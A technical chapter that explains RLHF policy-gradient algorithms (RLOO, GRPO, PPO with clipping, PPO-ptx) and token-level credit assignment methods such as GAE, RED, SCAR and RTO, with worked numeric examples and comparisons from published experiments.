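Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers in its group. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 1.118 for these scores.

| Answer | Score | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.342 |
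| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.447 |
| C | 0 | 0.667 | −0.667 | −0.447 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1.342 |

GRPO's average includes the answer itself, which seems to break the rule about baselines. It turns out to be harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, include a short proof that subtracting the group's average gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of answers. With four answers the factor is 3/4, so 2 becomes 1.5, and a larger learning rate makes up for it. Only the division by the standard deviation really separates the two methods. (This is the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample formula gets 1.291 instead, which shrinks all four advantages by the same 13%.)

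An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group, so the score required for a positive advantage rises as the policy improves. B's advantage is positive here because C and D are worse. If the policy improves until a group contains three answers that score 2 and one copy of B, B's RLOO advantage is −1, and training makes B less likely.

### Updating one token

Answer A begins with "Air scatters". Suppose that after "Air" the policy considers only three tokens: "scatters" with a probability of 0.2, "reflects" with 0.5 and "bends" with 0.3. Since it wrote "scatters", the next-token gradient on the three logits is +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Multiply by the weight, take a step of 0.5 directly on the logits, and apply softmax again:

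| Weight | "scatters" | "reflects" | "bends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1.342 (best answer in the group) | 0.362 | 0.378 | 0.260 |
| 1 (supervised step) | 0.315 | 0.412 | 0.273 |
| −1.342 (worst answer in the group) | 0.099 | 0.591 | 0.310 |

With a weight of 1.342, the logit for "scatters" rises by 0.5 × 1.342 × 0.8 = 0.537, and the other two logits fall by 0.335 and 0.201. The supervised step changes the logits in the same directions but by smaller amounts. RLOO's weight of 2 would raise the probability of "scatters" to 0.459, though a developer could offset the larger weight by choosing a smaller step size.

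The last row applies if "scatters" appeared in the worst answer of a group instead of the best. The probability of "scatters" then falls by 0.101, and 0.091 of that goes to "reflects" because it was already the most probable token. Nobody scored an answer containing "reflects", which would lead to the false claim that the policy should avoid. Unlike a positive weight, which makes a particular token more likely, a negative weight makes a token less likely, and what replaces it depends on the policy's existing probabilities.

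Positive and negative weights also have different effects when training repeats a step. If a positive weight raises the probability p of "scatters" from 0.2 to 0.362, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.64, so the next upward push is weaker. If a negative weight instead lowers p from 0.2 to 0.099, the factor rises to 0.90, so the next downward push is stronger. This matters less with fresh samples, because the policy seldom generates a token that has become improbable, but reusing an old sample can keep pushing that token down.

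As with next-token training, real steps are far smaller and also shift predictions elsewhere.

### PPO's probability ratio and clipping

Writing answers is slow, so developers would like to take several training steps with each batch. The policy gradient, however, only holds for answers drawn from the current policy, and after one step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for the difference with the ratio

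ρ = new probability of the token / its probability when the policy wrote it

A token that has become twice as likely counts twice as much, since the new policy would write it twice as often. The weight on the token's gradient is ρ × A, where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one and A is the advantage.

This correction alone can make training run away. A good token becomes more likely, its ratio grows, and the next step pushes it harder still. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximize

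min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Outside them, the objective can become flat, and a flat objective has no gradient:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative | no push | push down | push down |

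PPO stops adjusting a token's probability only when that probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, so PPO still corrects a probability that has moved the wrong way.

In the example, the probability of "scatters" rose from 0.2 to 0.362, a ratio of 1.81. This is above the limit of 1.2, so further steps on this sample don't push it up. Without clipping, the weight for a second step would be 1.81 × 1.342 = 2.43, and the probability would rise to 0.647. If the probability instead fell to 0.099, the ratio would be 0.49, and PPO would stop pushing it down.

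Clipping did not prevent the first jump because every ratio starts at 1, inside the limits. The learning rate alone determines the size of that first step. Even after clipping takes effect, the token's probability can move further because updates on other tokens change the same weights.

The limits are also relative, so a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it because its ratio can't exceed 1.11. PPO therefore restricts rare tokens most, and Lambert notes that these can include important reasoning steps that the policy hasn't yet learned to write reliably.

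### How much work clipping does

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. The best of several KL penalties, each measured against the policy before the update, averaged 0.74. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy, mainly because of one task.

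Those networks began untrained and had two layers of 64 units, so results from them may not apply to a pretrained language model. InstructGPT was trained with PPO for 256,000 episodes, each a single answer to a prompt, in batches of 512. The team split each batch into eight minibatches of 64 and used each answer only once, which comes to 500 batches and 4,000 updates. Clipping could not affect the first minibatch of a batch, because every ratio was still 1. With ε at 0.2, it could affect the other seven only if updates on earlier minibatches had moved a ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2.

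Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time per batch, on average, in their PPO runs on human-preference data. Turning clipping off, and then also removing the ratio, slightly improved results, if anything. They attribute this to pretraining and SFT having already concentrated the probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, which makes large, erratic updates rare. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but they had often started from weak models.

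Clipping matters more when developers reuse their samples, but it may not be enough to keep training stable. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO runs on Qwen2.5 models became less stable as the number of passes over each batch grew. Most of the models collapsed at eight or more passes, even with clipping on.

### What each method stores, computes and assumes

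| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Policy, reference, reward, value | Policy, reference, reward | Policy, reference, reward |
| Answers per prompt | One is enough | At least two | At least two, often dozens |
| Baseline | Value model's prediction | Average of the other answers | Average of the group |
| Rescaling by group | None | None | Divides by standard deviation |
| Weights within an answer | Can differ | All equal | All equal |
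| Reuse of samples | Ratio with clipping | None | Ratio with clipping |
| Usual place of the KL penalty | Each token's reward | The answer's reward | A separate term in the loss |

PPO's fourth network, the value model, takes a lot of compute because developers have to train it alongside the policy, whereas they only run the reference and reward models forward. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the value model is typically about as large as the policy, but the two sizes don't have to match. The InstructGPT team used a value model with 6 billion parameters for every policy, including the one with 175 billion.

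RLOO and GRPO replace the value model with more sampled answers per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. For the same total number of answers, each batch then covers fewer prompts. When the group is small, the baseline is also noisy, since the average reward of three other answers may be far from the policy's average reward on that prompt.

PPO relies on a network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer, which is hard to learn when the reward model scores only the finished answer. RLOO and GRPO don't use this prediction and treat the whole answer as a single choice. GRPO also relies on the assumption that a reward one standard deviation above the prompt's average should produce the same update on every prompt.

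GRPO needs no reward model only when something else, such as a program that checks answers, supplies the rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents it as a method that needs no reward model, but *DeepSeekMath* itself used one. *DeepSeekMath* also made only one update after each round of sampling, so every ratio was 1 and the clipping that gives GRPO its reputation as a relative of PPO had no effect. The method was therefore REINFORCE with group-normalized advantages and a KL term.

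### Comparisons on human-preference rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using the same reward model for every method on a given task. They trained policies with about seven billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on dialogues that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the policies' outputs with the datasets' own answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

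| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO without clipping or ratio | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, best of 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The method in the second row also changes the value model's role in computing the advantage. Removing clipping made little difference to the reward, so this change probably accounts for most of the improvement over PPO.

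The gap between PPO and the other methods is suspiciously large. On the Llama dialogues, the PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers. A policy whose answers are that short has probably gone wrong in a way that better tuning could fix. The comparison shows that PPO is easy to get wrong, which counts against it, but it doesn't show that well-tuned PPO would lose by 32 points.

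In the RAFT row, next-token training on the policy's own best answers beat both PPO and REINFORCE, although RAFT drew four answers per prompt and so had more text to choose from. Averaged over the three columns, RLOO led RAFT by 2.4 points with four answers per prompt and by 5.2 with two. Choosing which answers to imitate therefore seems to bring much of the benefit, and using the rejected answers adds to it. Adding random noise to the rewards also hurt RLOO less than RAFT. Noise can change which answer ranks first, and RAFT learns only from that answer.

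The win rates come from an AI judge, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimization. They also left GRPO out, which appeared in the same month. Later comparisons cover more methods but settle less:

- *MaPPO* (2025) compares RLOO with a method that trains directly on comparisons between fresh answers, using the same starting policy, prompts, reward model and budget. RLOO scored 6 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 15 points lower on Arena-Hard. The winner was the paper's own proposal.
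- *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains two policies against a reward model learned from preferences. GRPO earned less reward than DPPO, a variant whose limit is based on total variation, a measure of absolute change in probability. Raising a token from 0.01 to 0.02 is a large change as a ratio but a small one in total variation. A learned reward can rise without any improvement that people would notice, but the Qwen3 policy trained with DPPO also reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI model judges the answers.
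- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) includes three variants of GRPO and finds that the choice between token-level and whole-answer losses has different effects at different model sizes.

Nobody has shown that one of these algorithms is best for human preferences in general. A well-tuned value model may be worth training, but RLOO is the better-supported starting point because it removes a network and several settings without a measured drop in performance.

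### Distortions from dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose a reward model gives four answers nearly equal scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The standard deviation is a hundred times smaller than before, so GRPO's advantages are again 1.342, 0.447, −0.447 and −1.342. The policy gets the same push as it would if the scores were one point apart, even if the differences are pure noise. RLOO's advantages would shrink to a hundredth of their previous size.

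The KL penalty can't compensate, because GRPO adds it to the loss after dividing the scores. The penalty therefore counts a hundred times less relative to the score on this prompt, and it is weakest on prompts where the scores contain the least information.

Dividing also limits the effect of outliers. If A scored 5 instead of 2, its RLOO advantage would rise from 2 to 5, but its GRPO advantage would rise only from 1.342 to 1.646. B's advantage would turn negative under both methods, because A's higher score would raise the average above B's score of 1. A developer who doesn't trust very high scores may want to limit their effect this way, though a log-sigmoid reward also does so without magnifying trivial differences.

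Bay and Yearick note that when rewards are simply right or wrong and groups are large, plain averaging raises the success rate p, while GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that curve is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a question the policy answers correctly half the time and 4.6 for one it answers correctly 5% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more influence. On 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, it raised these questions' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

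That can sometimes help. Lambert points out that a question on which one sample in many succeeds may be the most valuable one to learn from, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, where the version without the division stalled. The argument applies poorly to human preferences. Four explanations of the sky's color with nearly equal scores are usually similar, with no rare success among them. When answers are marked right or wrong, a group with equal marks produces no update, but scores from a reward model almost never tie, so GRPO almost always has a difference to magnify.

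### Distortions from dividing by length

The policy gradient derivation sums the tokens' gradients. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO instead averages them within each answer, so the weight on each token is the advantage divided by the answer's length. For an answer with an advantage of −1.342, the weight is −0.134 per token if the answer has 10 tokens and −0.027 if it has 50. Among bad answers, longer ones are therefore penalized less per token, and among good answers, shorter ones are reinforced more per token.

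Lambert describes two alternatives. One divides the whole batch by its total number of tokens, so every token counts equally. The other divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length, which keeps the direction of the original gradient. In both, longer answers influence the update more because they contain more tokens. A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues combined the fixed constant with undivided advantages and named the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Apart from clipping and constant factors, Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO.

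Different teams therefore use the name "GRPO" for different calculations, which may vary in whether and how they use the standard deviation, the length and the KL term.

### What developers use in 2026

Bay and Yearick call GRPO the workhorse of current training on reasoning problems with checkable answers. Researchers also use GRPO with rewards learned from preferences, as in the comparison with DPPO.

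Papers differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps this division, the clipping and the KL penalty. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same month, drops the division, "following recent practice", but still averages over each answer's length. According to Lambert, many reasoning projects turn off the KL penalty.

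GSPO and CISPO handle the ratio differently. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. If one token in a ten-token answer has a ratio of 1.81 and the others have 1, the answer's ratio is only 1.06, so with a limit of 1.2, every token would still affect the update. CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but caps its weight instead of making the objective flat beyond the limit. The token with a ratio of 1.81 would still affect the update, with its advantage multiplied by 1.2. Lambert reports that both methods came from developers of large mixture-of-experts models, where token ratios are often unstable, and that smaller academic experiments may show less benefit.

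Large systems write answers with one piece of software and train with another. Even with identical weights, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding and other details. The copy of the model that writes answers is also often a few updates behind the copy being trained. The derivation ignores this mismatch, but much recent work deals with it. The common correction multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its probability in the training software to its probability in the writing software, up to a cap. Open Instruct, an open project, sets the cap at 2.

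Score centering is a newer correction for cases where the writing and training software assign different probabilities, which breaks the baseline argument. Suppose the writing software draws the three tokens after "Air" with probabilities 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, while the training software still has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With a constant weight of 1, the average push on the logits is no longer zero but +0.05, −0.05 and 0, the same as in next-token training on the writing copy's text. When the average advantage at a point in an answer is positive, training partly pushes the policy toward an outdated or rounded copy of itself, and when it is negative, away from that copy. Subtracting the group's average doesn't prevent this, because answers that share a good beginning can all have positive advantages. Score centering subtracts the unwanted push at each token. Lambert writes that many leading labs have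 quietly reported using it, and names two public adopters in a December lecture, Tinker's StableReinforce and Ripple-65B.

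## Dividing one reward among the tokens of an answer

Labelers judged answer A as a whole, but the policy wrote it one token at a time, and a long answer has hundreds of tokens. Credit assignment is the problem of finding which choices led to an outcome. RLOO and GRPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so the comma in answer A gets as much credit as "scatters".

Equal credit is still right on average. If answers with "scatters" tend to score higher, that token gets positive advantages more often than negative ones, while the comma appears in good and bad answers alike, so its advantages roughly cancel. But equal credit is noisy. If a reward is the sum of 100 independent contributions of similar size, one from each token, then 99% of the variation in any token's weight comes from the other 99.

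### One action or hundreds

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) contrast treating the task as a bandit problem, where the whole answer is a single action, with treating it as a Markov decision process, where each token is an action that the policy chooses based on the prompt and the text so far. PPO was designed for Markov decision processes, but common implementations mix the two approaches by applying the KL penalty at each token and adding the reward model's whole score at the last token.

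Both descriptions lead to the same average gradient, because the policy gradient is a sum of one term per token. The token description only adds the option of weighting tokens differently within an answer, which reduces noise if the weights are accurate. Zhong and colleagues note that supporters of REINFORCE see little need for such weights, because there is only one reward and the only randomness between tokens comes from the policy's own sampling.

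### Spreading the reward with a value model

PPO gets its token weights from the value model's predictions of the reward still to come. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the rewards that actually followed. Let Vₜ be the prediction just before token t, and rₜ the token's own reward. The surprise at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

This is the token's reward plus the change in the outlook. After the last token, V is 0. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the surprises from token t onward, with less weight on later ones:

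Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Some versions also discount future rewards, but language model training usually doesn't. In the three-token version of answer A, the rewards after the KL penalty were −0.03, −0.05 and 1.51. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.4 after the first token and 1.2 after the second.

| Token | Reward | Value before it | Surprise δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
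|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.03 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Second | −0.05 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Third | 1.51 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With λ at 1, each token's advantage is the total reward from that token on, minus the value before it. The first token gets 1.43 − 0.5 = 0.93, although the expected reward fell slightly when the policy wrote it. Most of that advantage comes from the large positive surprise at the second token. The third token gets little because a high score was already likely. With λ at 0, the advantages would be the surprises themselves, and training would make the first token less likely.

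The choice of λ depends on how far the developer trusts the value model. At 1, the predictions serve only as a baseline, so wrong ones add noise without changing the average update. A lower λ reduces the noise from later tokens but lets errors in the predictions bias the update. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 makes little difference over three tokens, but over fifty, the first token receives only 8% of the last token's surprise (0.95⁴⁹). If the value model has learned nothing and always predicts 0.5, nearly all of the score arrives as a surprise at the end, and with λ at 0.95 the early tokens of a long answer get almost no credit for it.

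Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. therefore started the value model as a copy of the reward model, whose scores already reflect much of what labelers like. The value model still needs a lot of training, because the reward model's outputs before the end-of-text token were never trained. Stiennon et al. also kept the value model's weights separate from the policy's. With shared weights, large early corrections to the value predictions could damage the language skills the policy gained from next-token training.

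### Redistributing the reward model's score

Another approach is to pay parts of the score earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model's head at every token and reward each token with the change in its output:

reward for token t = score of the text up to t − score of the text up to t − 1

Suppose the outputs for answer A are 0.2 for the prompt alone, then 0.3, 1.1 and 1.5 after the first, second and third tokens. Each token gets the change from the previous output, so the three tokens get 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4. These add up to 1.3, the final score minus the prompt's 0.2. Every answer to the prompt loses the same 0.2, so the ranking of complete answers stays the same.

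RED is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999. A potential is any number Φ that depends only on the text so far and is 0 once the answer has ended. Adding Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ to each token's reward changes every answer's total by the same amount, because the intermediate terms cancel, so the best policy stays the same. In RED, the potential is the reward model's output on the unfinished text.

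Other additions can create new incentives. For example, if every token about physics earned a bonus of 0.1, a policy could increase its total reward indefinitely by repeating "light".

Li and colleagues also prove that with exact value predictions, shaping leaves each token's advantage unchanged. RED can therefore help only by making up for the value model's errors. PPO with RED computes the same advantages as ordinary PPO with the partial scores added to the value model's predictions. A value model copied from the reward model already outputs those scores when training starts.

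The experiments fit this account. Li and colleagues trained three policies with seven or eight billion parameters on each of two datasets, and RED raised the average reward score in all six cases. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged better than the SFT model's minus the percentage it judged worse.

| Dataset | Policy | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar (general questions) | LLaMA | 2.0 | 39.0 |
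| Nectar | LLaMA 3 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Reddit summaries | LLaMA | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Reddit summaries | LLaMA 3 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED clearly helped in three cases and made no real difference in the others. The biggest gains came with the oldest model, where plain PPO did worst. Nectar is also weak evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4 produced its rankings.

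RED still earned more reward than plain PPO when the researchers added random noise to the token rewards while keeping each answer's total fixed. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the gains don't depend much on giving credit to the right tokens.

The results with RLOO are harder to explain, because its comparison of whole answers to the same prompt should cancel RED's constant shift. Yet on a safety dataset, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 and lowered the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%. Either this version of RLOO credited tokens separately or the runs differed by chance.

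### Shapley values

RED's partial scores depend on the order of the words, since an early token gets credit only for its effect on the reward model's score at that point. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the parts of a finished answer as players in a team and gives each part its average contribution to the score across every possible order of adding them.

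For example, suppose answer A is split into "Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red" and "so blue light arrives from all over the sky". The first part scores 1.2 alone, the second scores 0.4 alone, and both together score 2. The first part adds 1.2 to the score if it is included before the second and 1.6 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.4. The second part adds 0.4 or 0.8, so its value is 0.6. Shapley values always add up to the full score, and a part that makes the answer worse can have a negative value.

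The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so testing every combination of 24 tokens would take nearly 17 million runs of the reward model. SCAR reduces the number of runs by grouping tokens into phrases or sentences and by testing only combinations that respect the grammatical structure. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases.

| Task | Policy | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
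|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The table shows average reward on test prompts. Spreading the score evenly had no consistent effect, so SCAR's advantage seems to come from where it puts the credit. However, quality improved less than reward. On summaries, SCAR's lead of 2.75 points over plain PPO would mean a 94% preference rate under the Bradley-Terry formula, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries only 61.2% of the time. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers 56.3% of the time. The summary runs used a β of 0.05 and a one-billion-parameter policy. Huang and colleagues had seen two runs with that combination reach high rewards but write poor summaries.

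SCAR also depends on how the reward model scores text with parts missing. It replaces the missing parts with blank spaces, which makes the answers as unlike the reward model's training data as the partial answers scored by earlier methods. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) criticizes the earlier methods for this mismatch but presents SCAR as the solution.

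Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged because each answer's total reward stays the same. The proof doesn't cover the way PPO uses the rewards. PPO credits a token only with rewards that come after it, which is safe if the token can't change earlier rewards. In SCAR it can, because the Shapley value of each part of an answer also depends on the parts that come later.

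Suppose the policy has written the first part of answer A and could end it with a different phrase, which scores 0.9 alone and 1.9 together with the first part. The new ending's Shapley value is 0.8, the average of its score alone (0.9) and the amount it adds to the first part's score (0.7). PPO would therefore favor it over the original ending, which earns 0.6, even though the complete answer scores 1.9 instead of 2. The original ending's extra merit is credited to the tokens of the first part, which were already written when the ending was chosen. It is unknown how often real scores behave like this. RED avoids the problem because each of its rewards depends only on the text so far.

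### Token rewards from a DPO model

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, takes its token rewards from a second language model. Developers first train that model on the human comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which a later section derives. RTO then rewards each token in proportion to

log (probability under the DPO model / probability under the reference model)

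If DPO raised the probability of "scatters" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered that of "reflects" from 0.5 to 0.3, then with a coefficient of 0.1, "scatters" gets a reward of +0.069 and "reflects" gets −0.051. PPO trains the policy on these rewards.

According to Zhong and colleagues, RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO leveled off early. RTO differs from PPO in both the source of the reward and the way it is spread over tokens, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the reward more finely.

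Whether RTO changes the best policy depends on the DPO model and on the coefficients of the token rewards and the KL penalty. If the DPO model were exactly the best policy for the reward model's scores, its token rewards would add up to the score minus a constant for the prompt, as in RED. In practice, DPO learns a different version of the preferences, with its own mistakes. If the token rewards and the KL penalty have the same coefficient, the formula for penalized rewards gives the DPO model itself as the best policy. PPO can improve on that model only if the token rewards have a larger coefficient than the penalty or if developers add another reward.

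### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing rewards more finely can do harm. People judge sentences, for example by whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate. A single token's effect on a reward model's score may be mostly noise, and assigning credit to each token amplifies that noise.

Their method divides the score in two stages. It deletes single words from each sentence, up to three in separate trials, and records how the reward and the sentence's internal representation change. From these changes it estimates how each sentence affects the score, and a bargaining formula turns the estimates into shares that keep any one sentence from taking nearly everything. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens. In the actual update, each token's weight is

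answer's advantage × [(1 − m) + m × (token's share / average share)]

where m sets the strength of the adjustment and the method caps the ratio of shares. With an advantage of 1.342 and m at 0.5, a token with 1.6 times the average share gets a weight of 1.74, and one with 0.4 times the average gets 0.94. No token in a good answer gets a negative weight, so this method can't single out a mistake in an otherwise good answer. It also falls outside potential-based shaping. At a point where the advantage is usually positive, training favors tokens that tend to get large shares, even if they are no better than the alternatives.

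GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting answers from two small policies, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Against plain PPO, S2T-RLHF won 58.1% of comparisons and lost 28.4% on Gemma-2-2B, and won 56.8% and lost 29.8% on Qwen3-4B, with the rest tied. Against SCAR, it won about 46% and lost about 35% on both policies. The results were less consistent when a reward model was the judge, and SCAR won 49.6% to 44.4% on a set of adversarial prompts.

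The evidence on stability is mixed. In one run with a high learning rate, SCAR's rewards fell below zero for much of training, while S2T-RLHF's did not. Under normal settings, S2T-RLHF's training objective fluctuated less from step to step, but the differences were small compared with their spread. Late in training, S2T-RLHF's policy had drifted 60% further from the reference model than plain PPO's. It had drifted nearly as far as the policy trained with token-level credit alone.

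The ablations also fit poorly with the argument for sentences. The full method won 53.3% of comparisons with plain PPO. This fell to 51.4% when every sentence got an equal share of the reward, and to 48.5% when every token within a sentence got an equal share of that sentence's reward. The token stage, which Chen and colleagues treat as the risky part, therefore contributed more to the win rate.

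### Is finer credit worth it for human preferences?

All four methods beat plain PPO in most of their own tests, but plain PPO may be easy to beat. In Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, even methods that give every token equal credit beat it, probably in part because PPO was poorly tuned. A denser reward would also beat plain PPO if it compensated for an inaccurate value model.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by also running RLOO. With the LLaMA policy, PPO with RED led the SFT model by 39 points on Nectar and 33 on summaries, while RLOO led it by 5.5 and 12.5. This supports dividing credit more finely among tokens, but the evidence comes from one policy, and the percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests only 200 comparisons. RED's benefit was also much less consistent on the newer models, for which there are no RLOO results.

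Assigning credit more finely also makes training slower. Chen and colleagues measured 11.7 seconds per training step for plain PPO, 21.2 for S2T-RLHF and 27.0 for SCAR. RED adds very little time because the reward model already computes a hidden state at every token.

Answer length probably matters most. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. Answers in early preference training were around 500 tokens long, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on hard competition mathematics, and software agents can use more than 100,000. Research has shifted towards these longer tasks, and Zhang's survey sorts its 56 main methods into reasoning, agents and multi-agent systems, with no category for human preferences. For ordinary answers of a few hundred tokens, equal credit remains the sensible default, and RED is easy to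 try for a developer who already uses PPO.

### Value estimates from other answers

A good value model can help a lot, as *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows on mathematics problems. Its value model is given other answers to the same problem, each with its reward, before it predicts the value at each token. Before the first token, it can predict the average of those rewards, which is RLOO's baseline. As the answer continues, it can revise that prediction by comparing the unfinished answer with the others. The answer being evaluated must be left out of this context, because otherwise the value model would predict its reward perfectly and every advantage would be zero.

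The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To measure accuracy, they restarted answers from intermediate points and checked how often the policy then reached a correct answer. Access to other answers reduced the error in the middle third of an answer from 0.29 to 0.12. They then trained policies on 1,024 new answers and tested these policies on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems.

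| Value model | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other answers in context | 16.6% | 29.3% |

GRPO reached 19.0% with the same number of new answers. At λ = 0.99, the better value model made no difference, because it served mostly as a baseline. At λ = 0, where each token's credit is just the change in predicted value, the ordinary value model did worse than GRPO and the new one did far better. But the value model was also trained on a large collection of earlier answers, which GRPO did not use.

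Manvi and colleagues tested only mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards and left other kinds of reward to future work, so their result doesn't yet extend to human preferences. A mathematical solution can fail because of one wrong step, and other attempts at the problem help locate that step. But a preference for one answer over another may not depend on any single token. A value model trained on a reward model's scores would also learn to predict the reward model's biases.

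## Adding next-token training to the reward updates

The reward updates described so far train the policy only on its own answers to a fixed set of prompts. More than half of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and fewer than 3% asked a question about a supplied text. Every update changes weights that the model uses for all its skills, so reward training can damage skills that the prompts seldom require. Ouyang and colleagues observed this loss and called it an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they continued next-token training on pretraining text alongside the reward updates, a method they called PPO-ptx.

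### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx maximizes the sum of two averages:

average of [r(y) − β log (π(y) / ρ(y))] + γ × average of log π(x)

The first term averages the penalized reward over the policy's answers y to the training prompts. The second term averages the log-likelihood of texts x drawn from the pretraining data. The coefficient γ (gamma) sets the weight of the second term and is 0 in plain PPO.

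The two parts can pull the same token in opposite directions. As before, rewards push a token's logit by pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) on average, and text pushes it by qᵢ − pᵢ. Suppose that after "Air" the policy gives "scatters", "reflects" and "bends" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, that answers continuing with them earn 2, 0 and 1 on average, and that pretraining text continues with them 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. The combined pushes are:

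| γ | "scatters" | "reflects" | "bends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.26 | −0.35 | +0.09 |
| 1 | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.25 | −0.21 |

Above a γ of 2.6, the text outweighs the reward and "scatters" becomes less likely, although it leads to the best answers. (InstructGPT's γ isn't on the same scale, because its effect depends on how the software averages over tokens and examples.) Direct conflicts like this are probably uncommon, since little pretraining text looks like a customer's request. Most of the time the two parts act on different texts and affect each other only through the weights they share.

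For every episode, InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. A minibatch of 64 answers therefore came with 512 pretraining examples. The software computed the PPO gradient, then the pretraining gradient, which it multiplied by 27.8 and added to the PPO gradient before changing any weights.

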